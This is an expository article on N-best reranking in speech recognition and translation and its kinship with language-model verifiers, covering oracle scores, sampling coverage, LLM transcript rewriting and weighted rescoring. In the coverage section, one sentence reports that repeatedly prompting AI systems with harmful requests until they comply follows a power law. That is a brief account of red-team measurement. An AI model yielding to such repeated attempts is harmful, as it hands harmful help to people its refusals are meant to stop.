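# N-best reranking in speech recognition and machine translation, and what language-model verifiers owe to it

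## How a system can propose several answers and then choose one

N-best reranking is a way of choosing the output of a speech recogniser, a translation system or another program that turns an input into text. A first model produces a list of N complete candidate outputs for one input. A second model, or sometimes a fixed rule, scores each candidate, and the system returns the one with the best score. Speech researchers have used this method since 1989, and translation researchers adopted it later. Since about 2020, developers of large language models have used a similar method for mathematics problems. One model writes many solutions, and a second model, called a verifier, estimates which are correct. How much verifiers owe to the older method affects how much credit for them belongs to alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend.

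### What a recogniser and a translation system compute

A speech recogniser takes a sound recording and returns a string of words. No two recordings of a sentence are alike, so the recogniser cannot rely on an exact match with a stored pattern and has to work with probabilities. It must find the sentence W, out of all the sentences in the language, that is most probable given the recorded sound O. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, recalled how his group at IBM came to see the problem this way in the 1970s. He and his colleague Lalit Bahl had both written theses in information theory, and they saw speech as a message sent through a noisy channel, which distorts the words into a signal from which the recogniser has to recover them.

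Bayes' rule rewrites the probability in a more convenient form:

P(W | O) = P(O | W) × P(W) / P(O)

The recording stays the same whichever sentence is under consideration, so P(O) is the same for every candidate and drops out. What remains is the noisy-channel formula:

best W = the W that maximises P(O | W) × P(W)

The system chooses the output that maximises P(input | output) × P(output). In speech recognition, the first factor comes from the acoustic model, which estimates how probable the recorded sound would be if someone had spoken a given sequence of words. The second comes from the language model, which estimates how probable that sequence is as a sentence, regardless of the recording. According to Jelinek, the IBM group coined the terms "acoustic model" and "language model". The group's language model for natural speech was a trigram model, which estimates the probability of each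 word from the two words before it, using counts from a large body of text.

The same group began work on translation in 1987 and used the same formula with different letters. Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990) set out the method for French and English in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*. The system treats a French sentence F as a translation of an English sentence E that the writer first had in mind, and looks for the E that maximises P(F | E) × P(E). In a longer paper, *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation*, Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1993) named this the "Fundamental Equation of Machine Translation" and conceded that it was "fanciful at best" as a picture of human translators.

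The 1993 paper gives a reason, sound at the time, for not estimating P(E | F) directly, even though that is the quantity of interest. The translation models of the period gave most of their probability to strings that nobody would write, so a model that produced English directly would have left very little probability for well-formed sentences. In the product P(E) P(F | E), the translation model only has to favour strings with the right words in roughly the right places, because the language model favours good English regardless of the French. A string needs a high value from both models to rank first.

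*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2007) lists ten candidates that a recogniser produced for a piece of broadcast news, with scores for both factors. Three of them appear below. The scores are logarithms, so they are added rather than multiplied, and the score closest to zero is the best.

| Candidate | Acoustic score | Language score | Plain sum | Sum with language score × 15 |
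|---|---|---|---|---|
| it's an area that's naturally sort of mysterious | −7193.53 | −20.25 | −7213.78 | −7497.28 |
| it's an area that's not really sort of mysterious | −7221.68 | −18.91 | −7240.59 | −7505.33 |
| that scenario that's naturally sort of mysterious | −7189.19 | −22.08 | −7211.27 | −7520.39 |

"That scenario" fits the sound best, and "not really" is the most likely English. The speaker said the sentence in the top row, which doesn't have the best score from either model. Without weighting, the formula would have chosen "that scenario". The recogniser that produced this list multiplied the language score by 15, and with that weight the correct sentence wins. Bayes' rule doesn't include this weight, but both models are approximations, so engineers adjust the balance between them to reduce errors.

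### Why designers split the work in two

The formula defines the best output but not how to find it. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows about 10^43 ten-word strings, too many for any computer to score. Brown and colleagues therefore borrowed a search method from speech recognition that builds sentences piece by piece and extends only the promising beginnings. Beam search, a common method of this kind, keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring partial outputs at each step, or those whose scores are within a set distance of the best, and drops the rest. For example, a beam search that keeps two partial outputs might keep "set chart" and "set charts" after the second word and permanently discard "sat chart".

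A search of this sort restricts which models can take part in it, for two reasons that Chow and Schwartz gave in *The N-Best Algorithm* in 1989. First, some knowledge about language concerns words that are far apart, such as a subject and the verb that must agree with it, and tracking these links makes the search space very large. Second, a single search requires every model to predict words from left to right, which is awkward for a grammar or a model of meaning.

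The 2007 textbook draft explains another, more technical obstacle. Recognisers usually search with the Viterbi algorithm, which saves computation by keeping only the best path to each point and discarding the others. This is safe with a bigram model, where a word's probability depends only on the previous word. In a trigram model it depends on the previous two, so a path that looked worse on reaching a word may turn out better one word later, after the algorithm has discarded it.

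Chow and Schwartz proposed searching the whole space first with the models that narrow the field most for the least computation, then using the other models to score only the resulting short list. For instance, a bigram model might produce the thousand most probable sentences, and a trigram model would then replace the language score of each one. A full grammar required too much computation to use at every step of the search, but it could process each finished sentence in a fraction of a second even on the machines of 1989.

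They also saw a practical advantage in passing only a small amount of text between the stages, since one laboratory can build the recogniser and another the grammar, even on different hardware. The second stage can be almost anything that takes text and returns a number.

The second stage can never choose a sentence that the first stage failed to list. An error can therefore come from either the search or the models that score the sentences, and in 1990 Brown and colleagues gave a test for telling the two apart in a single search. The search is at fault if the correct translation has a higher score than the one the system returned, and the models are at fault if it has a lower score. Brown and colleagues also noted that fixing a search error may not fix the translation, because a better search may find a wrong sentence with a still higher score.

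### The working vocabulary

A candidate list, or N-best list, holds the N complete outputs that a system proposes for one input, usually with their scores. Chow and Schwartz give a list for the spoken command "Set chart switch resolution to high". Its first entry is "Set charts which resolution to five", and the correct sentence is fifth. The generator, here an acoustic model together with a simple language model, produces the candidates. The reranker is a second model that scores the complete candidates again. A grammar used as a reranker could reject "charts which resolution", but it would probably accept the fourth entry, "Set chart switch resolution to five". To choose "high" over "five", the system would need some information about the switch's settings.

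Long lists are repetitive. A lattice is more compact because it stores the candidates as a graph in which they share their common parts. The ten broadcast-news candidates differ only in their opening, which has six versions ("it's an area", "that scenario" and so on), and in whether "naturally" or "not really" follows it. A graph that branches at those two points stores twelve sentences, two more than the list, in a fraction of the space. A recogniser builds its lattice during the first search and usually records times and scores for each word.

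Word error rate is one of two measures of quality that recur in this literature. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) still treats it as the standard measure for speech. It is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the system's transcript into a reference transcript, divided by the number of words in the reference. For example, "Set charts which resolution to five" has three wrong words against a six-word reference, so its word error rate is 50%. The rate can exceed 100% because insertions count as errors.

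BLEU is the corresponding measure for translation, and a higher score is better. It computes the share of the output's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four that also occur in a reference translation, takes the geometric mean of the four shares, and lowers the score of outputs that are too short. If the reference is "Now let me mention some of the disadvantages" and the output is "Let me mention some of the disadvantages now", all eight words match, as do six of the seven pairs, five of the six triples and four of the five runs of four, which gives a BLEU score of about 0.87. The word error rate for the same pair is 25%, for one deletion and one insertion. Both measures penalize the output even though the two sentences mean the same thing. They only approximate a reader's judgment, and a reranker tuned to one of them inherits its errors.

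### The same steps with a verifier

A verifier is a language model trained to estimate whether a candidate solution is correct. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), a paper from OpenAI, pairs a verifier with a generator, which is a language model trained on school mathematics problems with written solutions. For each new problem, the generator samples 100 solutions, drawing each word at random according to the model's probabilities so that the solutions differ. The verifier takes the problem and one solution at a time and outputs the probability that the solution is correct. The system returns the solution with the highest probability.

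| Part | Speech recognition and translation | Language-model verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | acoustic or translation model with a simple language model | language model trained on worked solutions |
| List | the N highest-scoring outputs that a search finds | N solutions drawn at random |
| Scorer | a larger language model, a grammar or another source of knowledge | a second language model that estimates correctness |
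| Choice | highest combined score from both stages | highest verifier score |

N-best reranking and verifier-based selection have corresponding parts, but they score candidates differently. A speech recogniser that rescores its list with a better language model keeps the acoustic score in the total. Cobbe and colleagues rank by the verifier's score alone, so the generator's own probability doesn't affect the choice once the samples have been generated. A traditional language model estimates the probability of a sentence and needs only ordinary text for training, whereas a verifier estimates the probability that an answer is right and needs examples that a person or an automatic check has marked as right or wrong.

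### The language model changes places

In the noisy-channel systems, the language model scored sentences that another component had proposed. An experiment in the 1990 IBM paper isolates this role. Brown and colleagues cut English sentences into single words and used a trigram model, built for a speech recogniser, to rank the possible word orders. For 38 sentences with fewer than eleven words, the top-ranked order matched the original in 24 cases and kept its meaning in another 8.

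Today the language model usually proposes the answers. In many current recognisers, the part that writes the transcript is what the 2026 textbook draft calls "essentially a conditional language model". It predicts each next letter or word fragment from the audio and the text so far. It computes P(output | input) directly, whereas the IBM group had found it better to use Bayes' rule. A chatbot that solves a mathematics problem does the same, with the problem as its input.

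Jurafsky and Martin still describe the older role, in which a separate language model rescores the list from such a recogniser, because text is far more plentiful than transcribed speech. In the 2021 verifier system, language models both propose the answers and score them. The generator and verifier both start from GPT-3 models, and the verifier differs mainly in a small added component that turns its output into a score. "Language model" may therefore mean the part that scores answers in a 1990 paper and the part that proposes them in a 2021 paper, so any comparison has to go by what the model does in each.

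### Likeness, descent and reinvention

Two methods have the same form if their parts correspond, as they do in the rows of the table. Anyone can check this by comparing the methods, without knowing whether one influenced the other. For example, stack decoding, the search method IBM used for speech, has the same form as best-first search from artificial intelligence, but it came out of information theory. Jurafsky and Martin note that researchers saw the connection only later.

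A method descends from earlier work when its developers learned it from that work, directly or through a chain of papers, courses and colleagues. Statistical translation descends from speech recognition, and the evidence for this is about as good as such evidence gets. Jelinek describes after-lunch walks in the mid-1980s on which he and Robert Mercer looked for new fields where their speech methods might work. Several of the same people co-wrote the translation paper that followed, which cites the group's speech work for its search.

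Methods invented independently can be just as similar. In 1968 Vintsyuk used dynamic programming, the technique behind the Viterbi algorithm, to match spoken words against stored patterns. According to the historical notes in Jurafsky and Martin, other researchers did not pick up his result, and two more groups reinvented it in 1970 and 1971. The formulas alone don't distinguish this case from the IBM one. A claim that verifiers descend from N-best reranking therefore needs other evidence, such as citations, shared staff or the recollections of those involved.

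## Producing the candidates and measuring the best one on the list

An ordinary recogniser returns one sentence and, during the search, discards the alternatives a reranker needs. For example, "charts which" and "chart switch" have the same sequence of sounds and differ only in whether the "s" ends the first word or begins the second. When the search moves on to the next word, "resolution", the Viterbi algorithm keeps whichever beginning scores better and permanently drops the other.

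### The N-best algorithm

Chow and Schwartz changed what the search stores. Recognisers of the time cut the recording into short frames and represented each word as a chain of states, which stand for successive stages of its pronunciation (a hidden Markov model). At every frame, the Viterbi search stores one score per state. The N-best algorithm stores up to N and follows three rules:

- It keeps a separate record for each sequence of words that leads to the state, so "Set charts which" and "Set chart switch" both survive into "resolution".
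- It adds up the probabilities of paths that have the same words. The boundary between two words can fall a frame earlier or later, so many paths correspond to one sentence, and the sentence's probability is their sum.
- It drops a record if its probability is too far below that of the best record at the same state, and it never keeps more than N.

Schwartz and Austin (1990), in *Efficient, High-Performance Algorithms for N-Best Search*, reported a 20% higher error rate when the search scored each sentence by its most probable path alone instead of by the sum of its paths' probabilities. If the search uses the sum and its pruning thresholds are loose enough, it finds the N most probable sentences under the first-stage models. It needs at least N times as much memory at each state as a search for one sentence, but its computing time grew more slowly than N.

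Chow and Schwartz recorded the rank of the correct sentence for 215 test sentences. With a weak statistical grammar, the search chose among the equivalent of about 100 equally likely words at each step. The average rank was 1.8, and 99% of the correct sentences were in the top 24. With no grammar, the search chose among the equivalent of 1,000 equally likely words. About 20% of the correct sentences were then missing from a list of up to 100, so even a perfect reranker would have failed on them. They used an older acoustic model that made twice as many word errors as their newest, and they expected the newer one to produce better ranks.

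### The best candidate on the list

Four entries from their sample list for the command "Set chart switch resolution to high" are enough to show how researchers measure a list.

| Rank | Candidate | Wrong words | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set charts which resolution to five | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| 4 | Set chart switch resolution to five | 1 of 6 | 17% |
| 5 | Set chart switch resolution to high | 0 of 6 | 0% |
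| 6 | Set chart switch resolution to on | 1 of 6 | 17% |

The oracle score is the score a system would get if it always chose the best candidate on each list. For this command it is a word error rate of 0%, compared with 50% for the first candidate. If the list had stopped after four entries, the oracle score would have been 17%. Computing it requires the correct transcript, so it can be used to evaluate lists but not to choose from them. Averaged over a test set, it is the best score any reranker could get on those lists.

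When answers are simply right or wrong, the oracle score equals coverage, the figure that researchers report for language models that sample many solutions. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the best score on a problem's list is 1 when the list contains at least one right answer and 0 otherwise. The oracle score is the average of these best scores over all problems, so it is the share of problems with at least one right answer, which is the definition of coverage. The curve that Chow and Schwartz drew in 1989 is therefore a coverage curve. Their recogniser had a coverage of 99% at N = 24 with the grammar, and about 80% at N = 100 without it.

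Oracle scores and coverage differ in two small ways in practice. Word error rate gives partial credit, so a speech list can have a good oracle score without containing a perfect transcript. Also, a search returns the same list every time, but random samples differ between runs, so a sampling system's coverage is an average over possible draws.

### Faster lists and word lattices

A list becomes inefficient as sentences get longer. If a sentence has ten places where two words are equally plausible, it has 1,024 versions, each of which differs from ten others by a single word. Schwartz and Austin pointed out that N would have to increase significantly with sentence length for the list to include the correct sentence equally often.

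They tested two approximations. The first, Lattice N-best, runs an ordinary search for the single best sentence but saves every word that could have ended at each point, along with its score. When the recording ends, the program traces back through the saved words to produce the list, with almost no extra computation. But each word gets only one starting time, the one that suits the best preceding word, so a sentence with a different preceding word gets too low a score or disappears. The second, Word-Dependent N-best, keeps separate records for different preceding words but ignores anything earlier. It needs three to six records per state, compared with 20 to 100 for the exact algorithm.

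On 300 test sentences, all three algorithms ranked the correct sentence first about 62% of the time. With 100 candidates, the correct sentence was missing from the Lattice N-best list 8% of the time and from the Word-Dependent N-best list 4% of the time. The exact algorithm did about as well as the word-dependent one, but slightly worse at the bottom of the list, where its pruning had removed some correct sentences. A further technique cut the computation by a factor of 40. A quick forward pass scores the words that could end at each frame, and a backward pass uses those scores to follow only the promising paths.

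The saved words already form a lattice, and later systems passed the lattice itself to the second stage. The ten two-way choices above need only twenty word links in a lattice. In *Extensions to the Word Graph Method for Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition*, Ney, Ortmanns and Lindam measured the quality of a lattice by finding the path through it that best matches the spoken sentence. They called that path's error rate the graph word error rate, which is the lattice's oracle score. They built large lattices with a bigram model for 310 sentences of business news, pruned them to various sizes, and used a trigram model to choose the final path.

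| Links per spoken word | Best path in the lattice | Path chosen by the trigram model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,415.9 | 4.2% | 14.3% |
| 10.7 | 6.8% | 14.3% |
| 2.4 | 10.6% | 14.8% |
| 1.3 | 16.3% | 16.4% |

About 2.7% of the spoken words were not in the recogniser's vocabulary, so no lattice could have brought the error rate much below that. Going from 11 links per word to over 1,400 considerably improved the best available path but not the path the system chose. Beyond 11 links per word, the trigram model limited the system's accuracy. In some systems, a wider search even makes the output worse.

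### From beam lists to random samples

Neural systems often produce their lists with beam search, and these lists tend to be repetitive. Yang, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *CoVoGER*, a benchmark for correcting transcripts and translations in 15 languages, observe that the top candidates often differ only in punctuation or small function words. Such lists are poorly suited to choosing between solutions to a mathematics problem, because solutions that differ only in a comma contain the same mistakes.

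Random sampling gives more variety. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how adventurous the draws are:

new probability of word w = p(w)^(1/τ) / sum of p(v)^(1/τ) over all words v

If the model gives two words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.94 and 0.06, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.67 and 0.33. Higher temperatures produce more varied outputs but also more mistakes.

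Yang and colleagues compared lists of five candidates from the smallest of their speech recognisers. They measured the ordinary oracle score and the compositional oracle, which is the error rate of the best sentence that could be assembled from the words of all five candidates. Both are in errors per token, where a token is a word or punctuation mark. The sample list from 1989 shows the difference. Its first four entries don't include the correct command, but the second ends in "high" and the fourth contains "chart switch", so a combination of the two would be correct.

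| List of five | Best single candidate | Best combination |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 38.3% | 31.7% |
| Random samples, τ = 0.8 | 40.0% | 28.6% |
| Top beam candidate and four samples | 36.8% | 27.6% |

The top beam candidate alone had an error rate of 42.0%. Random samples were individually worse than beam candidates but together contained more of the right words, and the mixture did best on both measures. These averages are only a rough guide, because for a few languages the published oracle is worse than the first candidate, which is impossible if both come from the same list. In translation, by contrast, the best of five beam candidates beat the best of five samples, with BLEU scores of 39.6 and 36.8 for the larger translation model.

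Too much variety can also make the list worse. Wu and Chen, in *LLM-Driven Hypothesis Set Refinement for Enhanced ASR Post-Processing* (2025), tried a method that picks the ten most different candidates out of thirty. On clean recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, the ordinary top ten had an oracle error rate of 2.43%. The ten most different candidates differed mostly in their errors, and their oracle error rate was 6.27%, worse than the 4.64% error rate of the recogniser's first choice alone.

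### How coverage grows with the number of samples

In the simplest case, coverage for random samples follows from one line of probability. Suppose each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others. One sample is wrong with probability 1 − p, and all N are wrong with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one right answer is therefore

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If a model is right one time in twenty (p = 0.05), the chance that N = 100 independent attempts are all wrong is 0.95^100, or about 0.006. Coverage, the chance that at least one attempt is right, is therefore 99.4%.

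Real models do much worse than this, mainly because p varies between problems. The table shows coverage for three hypothetical sets of problems. In each set, a single sample is right 5% of the time on average.

| Chance of success per sample | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% on every problem | 5% | 40% | 99.4% | nearly 100% |
| 9.9% on half the problems, 0.1% on the rest | 5% | 33% | 55% | 82% |
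| A smooth spread, with many problems near zero | 5% | 31% | 71% | 90% |

In the second row, a hundred samples solve nearly all of the easier half of the problems and about a tenth of the harder half. Each easier problem gets about ten right answers, although one would be enough. This happens even when the samples for each problem are perfectly independent, because the loss comes from averaging over problems of unequal difficulty.

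The third row uses a beta distribution, the form that *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) assumes for the spread of difficulty. Its coverage follows a power law, and *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives this for any spread with a similar shape near zero. Suppose that for small p the density of problems is close to c × p^(α−1), where a smaller α means more very hard problems. For large N, (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−Np), and the average share of problems still unsolved is

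∫ c p^(α−1) e^(−Np) dp = c Γ(α) N^(−α)

where Γ(α) is a constant once α is known. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) spells out the cost. If every problem had the same p, a fixed number of extra samples would halve the unsolved share each time (about 14 samples for p = 0.05). Under the power law, each halving multiplies the number of samples by 2^(1/α). In the third row α is 0.5, so the factor is 4, and the system needs 400 samples to halve the share that it leaves unsolved after 100.

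*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports results for Pythia, a family of open language models, on 128 competition mathematics problems. The failure rate on each problem falls exponentially with more attempts, as the simple formula predicts, but the average over all problems follows a power law. The same pattern appeared when researchers repeatedly tried to get leading AI systems to answer harmful requests, counting compliance as success. One model, Llama 3 8B, was an exception. Its success rates didn't have the long tail near zero, and its average didn't follow a power law. This exception is good evidence that uneven difficulty causes the power law.

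Some problems may have a p of exactly zero, and no number of samples will solve those. Long fine-tuning can also lower a generator's coverage. High coverage can overstate a generator's ability because it includes lucky guesses. On a question with four options, ten random guesses include the right one 94% of the time.

Speech lists also improve slowly as they get longer. In *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap* (2026), the oracle word error rate on a harder part of LibriSpeech was 4.44% with 16 candidates and 3.53% with 128, so eight times as many candidates removed about a fifth of the errors. The pipeline drew the candidates as random paths through a lattice, and it drew 64 times as many as it needed so that enough would be left after it deleted duplicates.

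### Rewriting the list

The oracle score limits any system that has to pick a candidate, but not one that reads the whole list and writes a new answer. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2023) used large language models for this in *HyPoradise*. They had found that when the first candidate on a LibriSpeech list has a wrong word, the second candidate has the right one 34% of the time, though it is better overall only 14% of the time. A reranker can't take the right word from the second candidate without accepting the rest of that sentence.

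In the main experiment, OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper produced lists of five candidates, and language models were trained on pairs of a list and its correct transcript. A separate experiment gave GPT-3.5 instructions and a few examples but no further training. In one case, the speaker of a news sentence had said "Sinopec", but two candidates had "xinnepec" and "xinepec". GPT-3.5 wrote "Sinopec", which was in neither candidate, presumably because the sentence was about China's petrochemical industry.

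*Voice Memory for Agentic Speech Recognition* (2026) proposes a convenient way to compare such systems:

ratio = (first candidate's error − rewritten error) / (first candidate's error − oracle error)

A perfect reranker has a ratio of 1, and a rewriter that beats the oracle has a ratio above 1. The table gives this ratio for the trained LLaMA model of Chen and colleagues and for four tests of OpenAI models that were given only instructions. *HypR* (Wang, Lu and Chen, 2023) used ChatGPT. Wu and Chen used the later GPT-4o, as did Yang and colleagues.

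| Study and test | First candidate | Oracle | Rewritten | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, newspaper text read aloud | 4.5% | 4.1% | 2.2% | 5.8 |
| Airline queries | 8.3% | 5.2% | 1.9% | 2.1 |
| Noisy recordings | 11.1% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 2.3 |
| Accented English | 14.8% | 11.4% | 11.0% | 1.1 |
| TED talks | 8.5% | 3.0% | 4.6% | 0.7 |
| Telephone calls | 15.7% | 12.6% | 14.1% | 0.5 |
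| BBC programmes | 10.1% | 6.9% | 8.8% | 0.4 |
| Wang and colleagues, LibriSpeech clean | 4.6% | 2.4% | 6.1% | −0.6 |
| Wu and Chen, LibriSpeech clean | 4.6% | 2.4% | 4.0% | 0.3 |
| LibriSpeech other | 12.0% | 8.1% | 9.8% | 0.6 |
| Yang and colleagues, 15 languages | 26.8% | 25.5% | 23.8% | 2.3 |

(Yang and colleagues counted tokens instead of words. Chen and colleagues also tested interviews, but the oracle they give there is worse than the first candidate, so the comparison means nothing.)

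So rewriting can beat the oracle, but not reliably. The ratio was highest on the newspaper test, where the oracle was easy to beat because the best of the five candidates was hardly better than the first. On TED talks, the best candidate was much better than the first, and the language model recovered most of that improvement but did not match the oracle. Wu and Chen's overly varied lists also show that an oracle is easier to beat when the list is poor. With those lists, GPT-4o's rewritten transcripts had an error rate of 4.16%, well below the oracle's 6.27% but above the 3.97% it achieved with the ordinary top ten.

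Training on each type of speech also helped, but it doesn't explain the rewriter's whole advantage. Chen and colleagues trained a conventional reranker on the same airline transcripts, and it only reduced the error rate from 8.3% to 6.9%, while the rewriter reduced it to 1.9%. Much of the advantage probably comes from combining candidates, since no rewriter in their main experiment had a lower error rate than the compositional oracle on any test set. The model matters too. Wang and colleagues and Wu and Chen used the same LibriSpeech lists, on which ChatGPT added errors in 2023 and GPT-4o removed some in 2025, though the instructions also differed.

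In translation, the oracle is harder to beat. In *GenTranslate*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to combine five translations of each spoken sentence into one. This raised the average BLEU score for 15 languages into English from 27.1 to 30.1, but they give no oracle score for this test. In Yang and colleagues' test, the first candidate scored 31.1, GPT-4o's rewritten version 30.8, and the oracle, the best of five candidates, 39.6. Part of this gap comes from the measure, because a sentence has many good translations and the oracle picks the one that shares the most wording with the reference, which a rewriter cannot see.

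A model that rewrites transcripts can also produce text unrelated to the recording, which a reranker can't do unless the recogniser has already proposed that text. To measure this, Yang and colleagues counted transcripts that had more errors than the reference had characters, or that contained any text when the reference was empty. These made up 0.2% of one trained model's output in Swedish and 11.3% in Tamil. *Ask, Don't Guess* (2026) still uses the HyPoradise instructions as a baseline, but adds a safeguard that returns the recogniser's own transcript if the rewritten one is empty or too long.

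## Rescoring with language models and tuning the weights

A reranker can improve on the generator's first choice only if it uses information that the first search left out. Chow and Schwartz intended to get that information from a grammar. In 1991, two groups in the Boston area tried getting it from a complete second speech recogniser instead.

### A second recogniser as the reranker

In *Integration of Diverse Recognition Methodologies Through Reevaluation of N-Best Sentence Hypotheses*, Ostendorf, Kannan and colleagues combined a recogniser from BBN, the company that introduced the N-best list, with one from Boston University. BBN's system, Byblos, scored a recording frame by frame. The university's stochastic segment model scored each speech sound as a whole, which allowed a more detailed description of the sound but took too much computation to search all possible sentences. Byblos therefore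 listed 20 sentences, and the segment model scored only those.

Even on a short list, the segment model needs the start and end of each sound as input. When it reused the boundaries from Byblos, its first choice was right for only 56.3% of the test sentences, compared with 64.3% when it searched for new ones. A free search took about 300 times as much computation as reusing the old boundaries. Limiting the search to within a few frames of the old boundaries cut its computation by a factor of 30 with no loss of accuracy.

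The total score for each sentence was a weighted sum:

total = w₁ × Byblos acoustic score + w₂ × grammar score + w₃ × number of words + w₄ × number of speech sounds + w₅ × segment-model score

The three model scores are logarithms of probabilities. The two counts let the system correct a tendency to prefer sentences that are too short or too long. To set the weights, Ostendorf and colleagues minimised a generalised mean of the rank r of the correct sentence over S sentences:

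mean rank = ((1/S) × sum of r^p)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, the top of the list matters more, until the average depends only on how many sentences are ranked first. They used p = −1, with which ranks of 1 and 5 average to 1.7 instead of 3. They searched for weights along one direction at a time. The search tended to get stuck at settings that no small change could improve, so they started it from several different points.

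| System | Correct sentences, 1989 test set | Average rank of the correct sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Byblos, in the order of its list | 71.3% | 1.73 |
| Byblos, after rescoring the list with its own models | 75.7% | 1.75 |
| Segment model alone | 68.0% | 1.86 |
| Both systems together | 79.3% | 1.56 |

The correct sentence was on the list 98% of the time. Over half of the total gain came from rescoring with Byblos's own models, because the search that produced the list used approximations. The segment model added another 3.6 percentage points, although it was the weaker recogniser of the two. It helped because it made different mistakes from Byblos, which matters more in a reranker than overall accuracy.

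The gain disappeared on a new benchmark from February 1991, for which Ostendorf and colleagues set the weights on the 1989 sentences. Byblos got 73.0% of the sentences right with or without the segment model, and its word error rate was 5.3% without it and 5.6% with it. This was a harder test for the method, because they used a simpler segment model and left out the grammar score. But it is their only result in which the weights were clearly set on different sentences from those in the test.

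In *New uses for the N-Best sentence hypotheses*, Schwartz, Austin and colleagues at BBN described four further uses for the lists within Byblos. The most obvious was to connect the recogniser to a program that works out what a sentence means.

### Neural language models as rescorers

A recurrent neural network processes a sentence one word at a time and updates an internal state after each, so its prediction can depend on every previous word, whereas a trigram model uses only the last two. The longer context makes the recurrent network a better language model but very awkward to use in search, because two paths with different beginnings leave it in different states and the Viterbi algorithm can no longer safely discard one of them. Rescoring an N-best list avoids this problem.

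In *Recurrent neural network based language model* (2010), Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues tested a recurrent network on lists of 100 candidate transcriptions for sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. They combined the network's probabilities, weighted 0.75, with those of a conventional model that predicts each word from the previous four, weighted 0.25. The table shows word error rates on their development set, with both models trained on the same text.

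| Words of training text | Conventional model | With one recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 16.4% | 15.4% |
| 1 million | 15.1% | 14.0% |
| 6.4 million | 13.5% | 11.7% |

The networks' advantage grew with the amount of text, which suggested that they could still improve. The obstacle was training time, since the most complex networks took several weeks to train on 6.4 million words.

On the evaluation set, the recogniser's first choice had an error rate of 18.4%. Rescoring with a conventional model trained on 37 million words reduced this to 17.2%, and adding three recurrent networks reduced it to 15.5%. The oracle error rate of the lists was 9.5%, so the networks closed about a fifth of the gap between the conventional reranker and a perfect one.

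Mikolov and colleagues anticipated the objection that a weak recogniser is easy to improve, so they repeated the test on meeting recordings with a much stronger system. Its language model was trained on over 1.3 billion words. Networks trained on 5.4 million words of conversation lowered the error rate from 24.1% to 22.8%. This improvement was smaller than in the earlier test, but the baseline had been trained on hundreds of times more text than the networks.

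Translation researchers also tried neural networks on N-best lists first. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014) describes rescoring as a common use of neural language models in translation, and mentions a newer interest in networks that take both the source sentence and the candidate translation as input.

Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, built a network of this newer kind. Its two parts are both LSTMs, a type of recurrent network that retains information over long sequences. The first part reads the source sentence and turns it into a list of numbers. The second uses those numbers to assign a probability to each successive word of a translation. The network can therefore write a translation or score one from another system. They tested both uses on news text translated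 from English to French. For reranking, they used public lists of 1,000 candidates from a conventional system whose first choices had a BLEU score of 33.3, and scored each candidate by an even average of that system's score and the network's log probability.

| Network | BLEU when it translates alone | BLEU when it reranks the lists |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 26.2 | 35.6 |
| One network that reads the source sentence backwards | 30.6 | 35.9 |
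| Five networks that read it backwards | 34.8 | 36.5 |

Each network on its own produced worse translations than the conventional system, but using either one to rerank that system's output improved it by more than two points. Reversing the source sentence, which puts its first words close to the start of the translation, greatly improved the networks' own translations but hardly affected reranking. One likely reason is that the candidate list made up for some of the networks' weaknesses. The networks could produce only 80,000 different words and used a placeholder for anything else, including many names, while the candidates on the list already contained the names.

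The oracle BLEU score was about 45, so the best reranker achieved roughly a quarter of the possible improvement. Part of the gap again comes from BLEU rewarding wording shared with the reference translations.

Access to the source sentence probably explains part of the gain. In *genCNN* (2015), an LSTM language model that scored only the English raised the average BLEU score on two Chinese-to-English test sets from 34.87 to 35.55, again with 1,000 candidates per sentence. The paper's own network, which has a different internal structure, gained over 1.33 points. A model that scores only the English can give low scores to clumsy sentences, but it can't detect when a fluent one leaves something out. But the two papers use different languages, baselines and training texts, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

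### The log-linear score

Every system above adds up scores from several models, so each score needs a weight. Sutskever and colleagues used equal weights, which the noisy-channel formula also implies.

Och and Ney (2002), in *Discriminative Training and Maximum Entropy Models for Statistical Machine Translation*, argued that the formula's weights are right only if both models give the true probabilities, which no real model does. They proposed to choose the translation E of a source sentence F that maximises

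score(E, F) = λ₁h₁(E, F) + λ₂h₂(E, F) + … + λ_M h_M(E, F)

Each h is a feature, any number a program can compute from the two sentences, and each λ is its weight. The weighted sum of the features is the log-linear score. If the only features are log P(E) and log P(F | E) and both weights are 1, it reduces to the noisy-channel formula. The factor of 15 on the language score in the broadcast-news example is one such weight. Speech engineers had used these factors for years, and Och and Ney describe them as standard practice in speech recognition, but the noisy-channel account gave no justification for them.

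More usefully, a feature need not be a probability. Och and Ney tested three additions to a system that translated German conversations about appointments and travel into English. They added a count of the words in the translation, a second language model based on word classes, and a count of how many entries of an ordinary bilingual dictionary appeared in the sentence pair. The search program could not handle the dictionary count, so they applied it by reranking an N-best list.

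| System | BLEU | Error rate as judged by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Four basic features, all weights 1 | 43.9 | 35.9% |
| The same features, trained weights | 49.7 | 32.5% |
| With the word count | 54.1 | 29.9% |
| With the second language model | 55.0 | 29.1% |
| With the dictionary count | 55.2 | 28.8% |

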